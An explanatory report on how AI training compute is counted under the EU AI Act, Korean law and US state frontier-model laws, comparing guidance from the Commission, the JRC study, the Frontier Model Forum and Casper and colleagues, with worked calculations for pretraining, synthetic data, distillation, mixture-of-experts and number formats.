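# What counts as AI training compute: pretraining, fine-tuning, data, scaffolding, recomputation and discarded runs

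## What training compute is and what depends on the count

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into making an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers in the European Union, South Korea and several US states use it to decide which developers take on duties such as notifying a regulator, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. Most of these duties apply only if the developer's total for a model passes a legal threshold. The total is harder to determine than the threshold, because a modern model comes out of many months of trial runs, data preparation and repeated training, and someone has to decide which of that work to count. An industry body, the European Commission, a group of experts writing for the Commission's research centre and a group of independent researchers have each published guidance on this, and their answers differ.

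### Operations, parameters and tokens

A language model is a list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The developer starts with random values, and a training program adjusts them using text that software has split into tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word.

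Each training step has a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the computer runs tokens through the model to produce a prediction, usually of the next token. In the backward pass, it works back from the error in that prediction to find how each parameter should change to make the error smaller. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly and takes the next batch of text. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token (one multiplication and one addition), and a backward pass takes four. Using a finished model, including to write text for another model to learn from, takes only forward passes. A token that a model writes therefore takes about a third as much compute as a token it learns from.

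Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work and is easily confused in print with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. At the same rate, 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) would take about 1,000 such chips a year. Real runs need more chips or more time, because no chip keeps up its peak speed for long.

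Professional commentators also confuse total operations with operations per second. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would require about 320 billion A100s.

### How a developer makes a model

Researchers begin with experiments, training many small models to choose a design, a mix of data and the settings for the big run. Each small model goes through a complete training run, with forward and backward passes, but its parameters normally don't leave the lab.

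Meanwhile, other staff assemble the data. Removing duplicates and junk with simple rules takes little computation, but using a model to grade every document requires a forward pass over all the data. Many developers also use existing models to write new training text, known as synthetic data, which requires forward passes too.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens, over weeks or months on thousands of chips. Every token requires a forward and a backward pass. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

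In fine-tuning, the developer trains the same model further on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. This takes the same kinds of passes as pretraining, but fewer of them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a program or a second model scores them. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing rollouts takes forward passes and scoring them may take more, but only updating the parameters needs backward passes.

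Evaluation means running the model on test questions and simulated attacks to find what it can do and where it fails. This takes forward passes but does not change the parameters. Engineers also build scaffolding around the model, such as search tools, a memory, and a control loop that lets it work through a long task in steps. Writing that software uses almost no computation, but a model inside such a loop may run far more forward passes per task than one that answers in a single reply. After release, each user's request requires forward passes, and other companies may train the model again for their own purposes.

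In practice, training is messier than this order suggests. Runs crash and restart from a saved copy, developers abandon whole branches, and they may train a model further if it does badly in evaluation.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A legislator worried about dangerous capabilities would ideally regulate them directly, but nobody can measure them until the model exists, and the tests are costly and disputed. Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the best-known case for using training compute as a stand-in.

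Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through a chain of correlations. According to the scaling laws researchers have found, models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm, through misuse or because more people rely on them. All of these correlations are loose. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, and the harm a capable model does depends a good deal on who uses it and how well society is prepared. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is therefore "a very crude proxy" for risk.

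The advantages of training compute as a measure are mostly practical. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, and has good reason to when the run will cost millions of dollars. A regulator can then ask for precautions, such as better protection against theft, while the run is under way. Outsiders can check the figure to some extent, since the company that rents out the chips knows how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's code or data. More compute also costs more money, so a compute threshold can leave out most small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and earlier experiments. They also think the measure is hard to dodge, because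 with a given method, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, whereas one who wants a lower score on a test can often get it without weakening the model much.

Sara Hooker, whose criticism they answer, doubted in 2024 that compute tracks risk well enough and expected any fixed threshold to go out of date quickly. Methods do keep improving, so the same capability takes less computation each year. They reply that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter, like the 45 million monthly users that the EU's Digital Services Act uses to pick out very large platforms, and that closer evaluation of the models above the threshold should decide which safeguards those models need.

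That seems a fair defence of using compute at all, but two of the practical advantages depend on agreement about what goes into the total. Cutting compute weakens a model, but moving work from a stage that counts to one that doesn't may not weaken it at all. A chip provider's records give hours of use, which alone don't show whether the customer was pretraining the released model or running an unsuccessful experiment. As Heim and Koessler point out, the scaling laws they rely on describe pretraining, so the evidence that capability rises with compute covers only that stage.

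### The thresholds and what they trigger

The EU AI Act sets the lowest of the current thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion.

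The Commission could begin to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. This matters for training compute because developers hold most of the records needed for a full count.

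In the United States the threshold is ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced a reporting duty at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws adopted the same number. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier model", a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use the same definition almost word for word. (The official Illinois web text omits the superscript and prints the threshold as "1026".) The California and New York laws also cover a developer that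 has started training and intends to use that much compute, so an advance estimate can create duties.

All three states have two tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a basic report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, for example a loss of control over the model that injures someone. Developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must do more. They have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Catastrophic risk here means a serious chance that the model will contribute to killing or badly injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The differences lie mainly in timing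 and in outside control:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Time limit for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement that large developers must file | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
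| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year |

Of the three thresholds, only California's is in force at the end of 2026; Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives its starting date. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. In New York, a large developer that fails to publish or report as required, or breaks its own framework, will risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

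South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Its compute threshold is set in the implementing decree. According to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft imposes safety duties on an AI system only if its cumulative training computation is at least 10^26 FLOP and it also meets criteria announced by the science minister. The US government's International Trade Administration gives those further criteria as state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry would keep the draft largely unchanged and suspend fines for a time. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists the duties as a risk management plan,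 measures to protect users over the system's whole life, and reporting. The Korean wording applies the threshold to a "system", which can include more than one model, whereas the European and American laws apply theirs to a model.

### A model near the line

Pretraining a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. This is 10% below the European threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk does not apply if the developer counts only pretraining.

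Fine-tuning can push the total over the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put it at usually around 1% of pretraining compute, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. Adding 1% brings the total to 9.09 × 10^24, still below the threshold, while adding 14% brings it to 1.026 × 10^25, which is above it. Synthetic data can have the same effect. Suppose fine-tuning took only 1%, but a larger model with 500 billion parameters generated a trillion tokens of the training text. At two operations per parameter per token, generating that text took another 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.009 × 10^25. Whether the developer must notify the Commission then depends on whether the larger model's compute counts toward the total.

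Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pretraining compute. They argued that fine-tuning used little compute, that the scaling laws did not cover it, and that measuring it again for every new version would be a burden. They also thought the exact method of measurement was "not critical" while the compute used in the largest runs was growing fourfold each year. At that rate it grows 10% in about 25 days, so a developer at the frontier will soon be far past the threshold however it counts. This is little help to the company that made the invented model, because its next model may be no bigger and its duties under the Act depend on a 10% margin. Heim and Koessler also say that work after pretraining can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so the operations they proposed to leave out may be the ones that make a model capable enough to worry about.

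## Deciding where a model's development begins and ends

To decide whether synthetic data puts the hypothetical model over the European threshold, its developer needs a general rule for which work counts as developing a model. The rule must set when counting starts and stops, how closely a computation must be tied to the model to count, and where one model ends and the next begins. The laws settle only part of this. People who have written guidance fill in the rest differently, largely because they want the compute figure for different purposes.

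### The wording of the laws

The EU AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. The Act explains this phrase only in recital 111, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties itself. According to the recital, the total includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

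Since synthetic data is on that list, work can count even if it doesn't change any parameters. The rest of the phrase is harder to apply. If what counts depends on intention, an experiment meant to improve the model counts even if it failed. "Prior to deployment" suits a product that a company finishes before selling it, but AI companies often keep training a model after its release.

California defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, without mentioning capabilities or intentions. According to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), that total has to cover the "original training run" as well as later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" that a developer makes to a "preceding foundation model".

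Neither this law nor the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which shares its wording, defines "original training run", "material modifications" or "preceding foundation model". A developer therefore has to decide whether the original run includes generating its training data or an earlier attempt that crashed. "Material" could refer to the amount of compute or to a change in the model's capabilities or risk. For example, fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little compute but may raise the risk a good deal. The phrase "preceding foundation model" doesn't specify whose model it was, which matters to a company that starts from someone else's. Because the law says only what the total "shall include", other work might count too.

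Lawmakers in both states had considered more specific rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Companies would have had a number to check instead of the word "material". New York's original RAISE Act also covered any model that a developer made by knowledge distillation, which means training it to imitate a frontier model's outputs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature removed this rule when it adopted California's definition.

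Californian officials have little power to fill the gaps. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, and the Department of Technology now sends them annual recommendations. These can cover the definition of "frontier model", as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, but they are addressed to the Legislature and give developers no guidance on what to count. SB 53 leaves a related decision to the companies. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and large developers set out in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial.

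### When the count starts and stops

European developers have more guidance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on what to count. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It can also amend or withdraw them. The Commission's web page dates the guidelines 18 July 2025 and, as of May 2026, listed no revision. A legal update on Mondaq (2026) dates them 18 July 2026 but mentions no new content, so the year is probably an error.

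The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with "the large pre-training run", the main run that uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. The Commission treats anything the same provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model's life.

The compute count starts before this lifespan does, because the Commission includes the generation of some synthetic data, which has to exist before a model can train on it. The count also continues after release. A provider should estimate the total before starting the large run, since it has to reserve the chips by then, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. If the estimate is lower, the provider should track compute for the rest of the model's life and notify the Commission if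 the total later reaches the threshold. For example, if a developer releases the invented model at 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP and then trains it further every month, using 10^23 FLOP each time, the tenth update takes the total past 10^25 FLOP.

Counting work done after release is hard to reconcile with the words "prior to deployment" in recital 111. Perhaps each update is a new deployment, so all training before it counts as "prior". That would fit the instruction to keep monitoring, though the Commission does not say so explicitly. The American wording avoids the problem because it covers "any subsequent" fine-tuning and has no end date.

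### How closely the work must be tied to the model

For the threshold of 10^25, the European Commission asks providers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The test is therefore whether the compute improves the model, rather than whether it was intended to, as in the recital. Providers can leave out a failed experiment in generating data, for example, even though it was meant to improve the model. The Commission also excludes compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". Without some such limit, the total for a new model would include most of the company's past research.

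The Commission uses a narrower test for a lower threshold. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of such models have basic duties on documentation and copyright. For this threshold, providers count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The Commission wanted a simple test because many small companies have to check whether they are above 10^23. A developer can therefore have two correct totals for the same model. The invented model has 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP on the narrow test and, if its synthetic text is not public, 1.009 × 10^25 on the wide one.

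The Commission does not explain how direct a contribution has to be. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) work out a similar test in more detail in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (the JRC study). They count a computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or creates "model-specific inputs that depend on the current model state".

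Erben and colleagues take their example of such inputs from AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go entirely through games against itself. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on the resulting move took only about 10^11 FLOP, so counting just the parameter updates would leave out more than 99% of the computation. They include the search because the positions it produced were useful mainly for training that model at that stage.

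By contrast, a standard dataset or text written by another model can be used to train any number of models. Erben and colleagues treat both as shared resources and exclude the compute used to produce them, though they acknowledge that recital 111 suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic data.

The JRC test classifies work by which model it belongs to rather than by how much it helps. Good text from a stronger model may improve a model as much as the model's own scored attempts do, but only the compute for the attempts counts. Erben and colleagues describe their approach as including everything by default, which is a little misleading because the default applies only to compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. Much of the disputed work does not meet that condition.

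Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a much wider count. Under the first of their seven principles, a developer counts all the compute it spends "upstream of the final AI system". This includes operations that the model could in theory do without, such as multiplications by zero, if the chips performed them. It also includes work outside the final training run, such as preparing data or training a teacher model for the final model to imitate. The developer only has to determine whether a computation was part of the project, not whether it improved the model. Casper and colleagues exempt resources that anyone can get for free and work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.

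The total can differ severalfold depending on the test. Suppose the developer of the invented model also trained the 500-billion-parameter model that generated its synthetic text. Training that larger model on 10 trillion tokens took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would exclude both this training and the compute used to generate the text, for a total of 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission would count generating the text but not training the larger model, for a total of 1.009 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the Casper principles, both count, and the total is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

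### What counts as one model

All these tests assume it is clear which model the count is for. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives the clearest rule in its May 2024 issue brief, *Measuring Training Compute*. Under this rule, several components count as one model only if the developer has trained them together end to end for at least part of the time. In end-to-end training, the error in the final output passes back through all the connected parts, so they adapt to each other.

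If a company trains an image model and a language model separately, joins them, and trains the combination further, the Frontier Model Forum would count all the compute toward a single model. But a chat model and a safety filter that the company has never trained together remain two models with separate totals, even if every customer uses them as one product.

This rule can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If two components each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and only software connects them, they count separately and both are below 10^25. Training them together, even briefly, makes them one model with more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Forum sets no minimum length for that training.

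The opposite problem arises when one pretraining run leads to several products. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and then makes a chat version and a coding version, using another 6 × 10^23 for each. Each version totals 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold, but the pretraining and both rounds of further training add up to 1.02 × 10^25, which is above it. The Forum treats the two versions as variants with separate totals. If several variants exceed a threshold, it would have the developer report only the best one in each fixed period, such as six months.

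The European Commission's position on such variants is less clear. Its guidelines treat all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, which suggests adding the compute for the two versions together. But the Commission's test for counting compute is whether it contributed to the model's capabilities, and the compute for the coding version contributed nothing to the chat version's, which suggests counting them separately. The annex does not resolve this conflict.

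### What the number is for

Erben and colleagues want a figure that predicts how capable a model is, so that regulators can identify the 10 to 20 most advanced. A narrow count has considerable advantages for that purpose. No scaling law covers a total that also includes the compute used to train a teacher model or create a shared dataset. A narrow rule based on parameter updates is also fairly stable, which matters because companies plan years ahead. A rule that named particular techniques would need rewriting whenever researchers came up with new ones.

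The Frontier Model Forum also treats compute as a proxy for capability, so it leaves out operations that do not make the released model more capable. It would prefer thresholds based more directly on capability, but accepts compute until better measures are ready.

The Commission has the same aim, but its wider test can count the compute behind improvements from any source. If developers find that they get a better model by spending compute on data than by training for longer, the total still rises under the Commission's test, whereas under the JRC test it would stay the same or fall. The Commission's test seems stronger, as long as the Commission can tell what contributed to a model and what didn't.

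EU law also has ways to correct cases where a model's compute count puts it on the wrong side of the threshold. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's definition of a frontier model allows neither correction, so mistakes about what to count matter more there.

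Casper and colleagues mainly want a count that developers can't easily manipulate. Such a count measures the size of a developer's project better than the ability of one model, but project size can be what a lawmaker needs to know. A company that can afford 4 × 10^25 FLOP for a project can probably afford safety tests as well, even if the model it releases took only a quarter of that compute. Californian legislators had a similar concern when they wrote of tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A broad count is also easier to check from outside, because chip records don't separate one activity from another.

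Simple reporting matters most when many companies have to count compute, or when one company has to count it for many versions of a model. This is the main argument for the Commission's narrow test at 10^23. It is also why the Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5% and wants reports on only the best variant. The Forum argues that reporting on every variant would be extremely expensive and add little information. That is plausible for minor variants, but the developer could choose the best one using its own private tests, and a regulator would have little evidence to check that choice against.

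### Moving work out of the count, or dividing it up

A narrow test gives developers a reason to move work outside it. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." Their main concern is what they call the distillation loophole. A company trains a large teacher model, keeps it in-house and uses its outputs to train a smaller model with far less compute. If only the smaller model's training counts, the total omits most of the compute used. Erben and colleagues, whose own test leaves out the teacher's training, admit that any definition encourages designs that comply technically while defeating its purpose.

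Casper and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which made its V3 model partly by distilling its more powerful R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 excludes the compute used to train R1. This was a publicised budget, not a legal filing, so it shows how misleading a partial count can be, but not that anyone has used one to escape a duty.

How much a developer could gain in this way also depends on the law. In the EU, the duties fall on providers that place a model on the market, so a teacher model used only inside the company may not trigger them. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it releases that model. A large company that trained such a teacher would still need a safety framework, though it would not have to publish a frontier model report when it released the smaller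 model.

A broad test is harder to evade, but much of the work it counts serves more than one model. Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP to generate a dataset and then trains five models on it, using another 10^24 for each. If each model's total includes all the compute used to generate the dataset, all five exceed the European threshold, and their totals add up to 5.5 × 10^25 although the company's chips performed only 1.5 × 10^25 operations. If each total includes only an equal share of that compute, it comes to 3 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The company could then lower each model's total by training more models on the same dataset. Neither the Commission's annex nor the Casper principles includes a rule for dividing shared work.

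Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone could base such a rule on evidence. They argue that even with complete records, it would be exceptionally difficult to work out how much of a helper model's compute went into improving the main model's data. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research will always be a grey area, and want developers to justify their choices in an itemised report. They also suggest that lawmakers might put duties on developers or on families of related models instead of on single models, but they do not work out how. The American state laws partly do this, since their heavier duties depend on a company's revenue, which nobody has to divide between models. But those duties apply only to a company with a model above the threshold, so the company still has to decide which compute counts towards that model.

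## Counting the main training run

Pretraining counts in full under whichever test a developer applies, and it is usually the largest item in the total. Software tools called profilers can count operations while a program runs, but *Please Report Your Compute* (Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu, 2023) found that they sometimes count too many or too few. Developers therefore estimate pretraining compute, either from the model's design and the amount of data or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

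### From parameters and tokens

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The forward pass does this once with each table, so it takes two operations per parameter.

The backward pass takes four because it has two such jobs in each layer of the model. The computer works out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can pass the error back to the layer before. It also works out how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them. Over a whole run, the six operations per parameter for each token add up to

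C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this approximation to study how models improve with size, and the European Commission cites them for it. Adjusting the parameters adds almost nothing, because the computer does it once per batch of text, and a batch can hold millions of tokens.

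It is easy to put the wrong numbers into the formula. D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trains on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the dataset size instead would make the total 164 times too low. The total also depends on what counts as an operation. Sevilla and colleagues point out that some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total.

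Kaplan and colleagues also leave the embedding table out of P, while the Commission uses all the parameters. This table holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and looking up an entry takes hardly any arithmetic. The difference is negligible for a large model. If the invented model with 100 billion parameters represents each token by 10,000 numbers and has Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, its table holds 0.5% of its parameters.

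### The cost of long texts

A bigger omission is attention, which lets each token in a language model draw on the tokens before it. Attention compares each token with the earlier ones, and 6PD misses these comparisons because they involve no parameters. The work per token grows with the context, the length of text the model handles at once.

Kaplan and colleagues give the size of the missing term. In a standard design, attention adds a fraction of about

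context ÷ (12 × width)

to the six operations per parameter, where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. They mostly trained with contexts of 1,024 tokens on models wide enough for the fraction to be small, so they left it out.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how much attention can now add to training compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times their product is 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's published figure of 3.8 × 10^25. However, Meta trained the model first with a context of about 8,000 tokens and then with much longer texts, to extend the context to 128,000. Given the model's width of 16,384 (*Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment*, 2026), attention adds about 4% at 8,000 tokens and 67% at 131,000. Erben and colleagues estimate that the long texts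 made up about 5% of the training. With that mix, attention adds 7% on average and the total is 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches their more detailed calculation.

They consider the discrepancy small and recommend 6PD for most purposes. For Llama, the discrepancy makes no legal difference in Europe, since both totals are about four times the threshold. It would matter for the invented model. If that model had a width of 10,000 and the same mix of short and long texts, attention would add nearly 12%, raising pretraining alone from 9 × 10^24 to 1.006 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

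The Commission seems to have made a mistake here. It allows the simple formula for "large" models, which a footnote defines as those whose number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the context length. The original condition, from Kaplan and colleagues, is that the model's width is well above that threshold. Almost any language model meets the Commission's version. A model with a billion parameters would meet it even with a context of a billion tokens. Llama meets the original condition at 8,000 tokens but not at 131,000, because one twelfth of that context is about 10,900, which is already two thirds of the model's width.

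### From chips and time

The second method needs no information about the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the utilisation, the share of that speed the run achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of 50%, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. If the chips are of different types, the developer uses a weighted average of their speeds.

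Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers for outsiders to find out. Erben and colleagues say it is normally 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. The Frontier Model Forum describes a cruder method that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves out utilisation. At 20% to 60% utilisation, this overstates the total by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 5. It is still a useful first check, because there is no need for a more precise estimate if this one is already below the threshold.

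Erben and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 H100 chips. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI hardware, quotes a utilisation of 38–43% from Meta's report. At that rate, the chips perform 6.2 to 7.0 × 10^18 operations per second and would need 63 to 71 days of uninterrupted training to reach 3.79 × 10^25 operations. This fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues consider usual for a leading model.

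Suppose an outsider knows that the run took 70 days but has to guess the utilisation. At 38% the total is 3.7 × 10^25, at 43% it is 4.2 × 10^25, and at the 50% used in the Commission's examples it is 4.9 × 10^25. The last figure is 29% above Meta's own, entirely because of the assumed utilisation. An error in the time would have a similar effect. The hours on a rental bill include idle periods and any training repeated after a failure, so the hardware-based total can be larger than the architecture-based one.

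A developer can measure utilisation instead of guessing it, but this makes the hardware-based estimate less independent of the architecture-based one. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by the operations the architecture requires per token, then dividing by the hardware's peak speed. The hardware formula multiplies utilisation by peak speed, which largely cancels that division and returns the architecture-based total.

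Experts disagree about which method to prefer. Sevilla and colleagues find the architecture-based method generally more accurate, and the hardware-based method often easier for complicated models. The Frontier Model Forum also considers the architecture-based method more precise. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both, but favour the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a company's designs. However, it can't separate two activities running on the same chips, which seems a serious weakness in Europe, where the Commission wants developers to count some activities and leave out others.

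### Parameters that do less work

The formula 6PD assumes that every parameter is used to process every token and that training adjusts all of them. The first assumption is false for many models. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into parts called experts, and a small routing program sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose such a model has 500 billion parameters, uses 40 billion for any one token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP if P is the active parameters and 4.5 × 10^25 if P is the total. The chips did only the smaller amount of work, and Erben and colleagues count active parameters.

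The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but offers the formula only for dense models, in which all parameters are active. For other designs, developers multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which again gives the smaller figure. Applying the formula to the mixture-of-experts model in this example would overstate its training compute more than twelvefold.

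Sparsity within a layer makes compute harder to count. Some Nvidia chips can skip multiplications by zero when half of the parameters in each small group are zero. Erben and colleagues count only the operations on non-zero parameters. Casper and colleagues would also include the multiplications by zero that chips perform in many sparse models and in dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

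These rules give the same answer when the hardware skips multiplications by zero. When it doesn't, the Casper principles give twice the total for a model with half its parameters at zero. Erben and colleagues' hardware-based method would also count the wasted multiplications, so their two methods would differ by a factor of two even with accurate measurements. For chips that do skip zeros, the estimator also has to check whether the manufacturer's advertised speed includes the skipped operations.

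The second assumption fails when some parameters are frozen. A developer sometimes adds new parts to a finished model and trains only those. In its image experiments, Meta trained a component that connects an image model to Llama while keeping Llama's parameters fixed. The computer still runs tokens forward through the frozen layers and passes the error back through them to reach the new parts. But it doesn't calculate how to adjust the frozen parameters, which saves two of the six operations.

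Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations per token for each frozen parameter. If a developer freezes 90 billion of 100 billion parameters, each token takes 4.2 × 10^11 operations instead of 6 × 10^11, or 30% fewer. Four is too many if all the frozen layers come before the first trainable one, because training then doesn't need to propagate the error back through them, and only the two operations of the forward pass remain.

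### Number formats

Computers can store a number in more or fewer bits. Training once relied mostly on 32-bit numbers, but 16 bits are now standard and some developers use 8. Each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed. The Frontier Model Forum, the Commission, and Erben and colleagues all count every operation equally, however many bits it uses. Erben and colleagues' reason is that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. A count that gave less weight to operations using fewer bits would therefore predict capability less well.

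The format still matters in the hardware-based method, because H has to be the peak speed for the number format the chips used. If a run uses 8-bit numbers and its utilisation refers to the 8-bit peak, entering an H100's 16-bit speed halves the total. When a chip handles several formats at once and no one can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the speed for the shortest format. They accept that this may overestimate the total. It could nearly double the total, which would put the invented model far above the European threshold.

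Training compute is hard to count for models with one-bit parameters. Each parameter has only two possible values, such as +1 and −1, so the computer can add or subtract an input instead of multiplying it. Erben and colleagues suggest, based on energy use, that the coefficient in 6PD could fall to 0.16 for BitNet, a design of this kind. By their figures, multiplication and addition consume a total of 7.66 picojoules in an ordinary 16-bit model and 0.20 in BitNet. The ratio is about 38, and 6 divided by 38 is 0.16.

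This conflicts with their own guidance, under which developers should count all operations equally, regardless of precision, and for BitNet should count the operations actually performed. An addition therefore counts as one operation even if it uses a thirty-eighth of the energy. Even if one-bit parameters removed every multiplication from both passes, three additions per parameter per token would remain, and the coefficient would be 3. The invented model would then total 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. With a coefficient of 0.16, it would total 2.4 × 10^23, so a developer could multiply the parameters or the data by about 40 before reaching the threshold.

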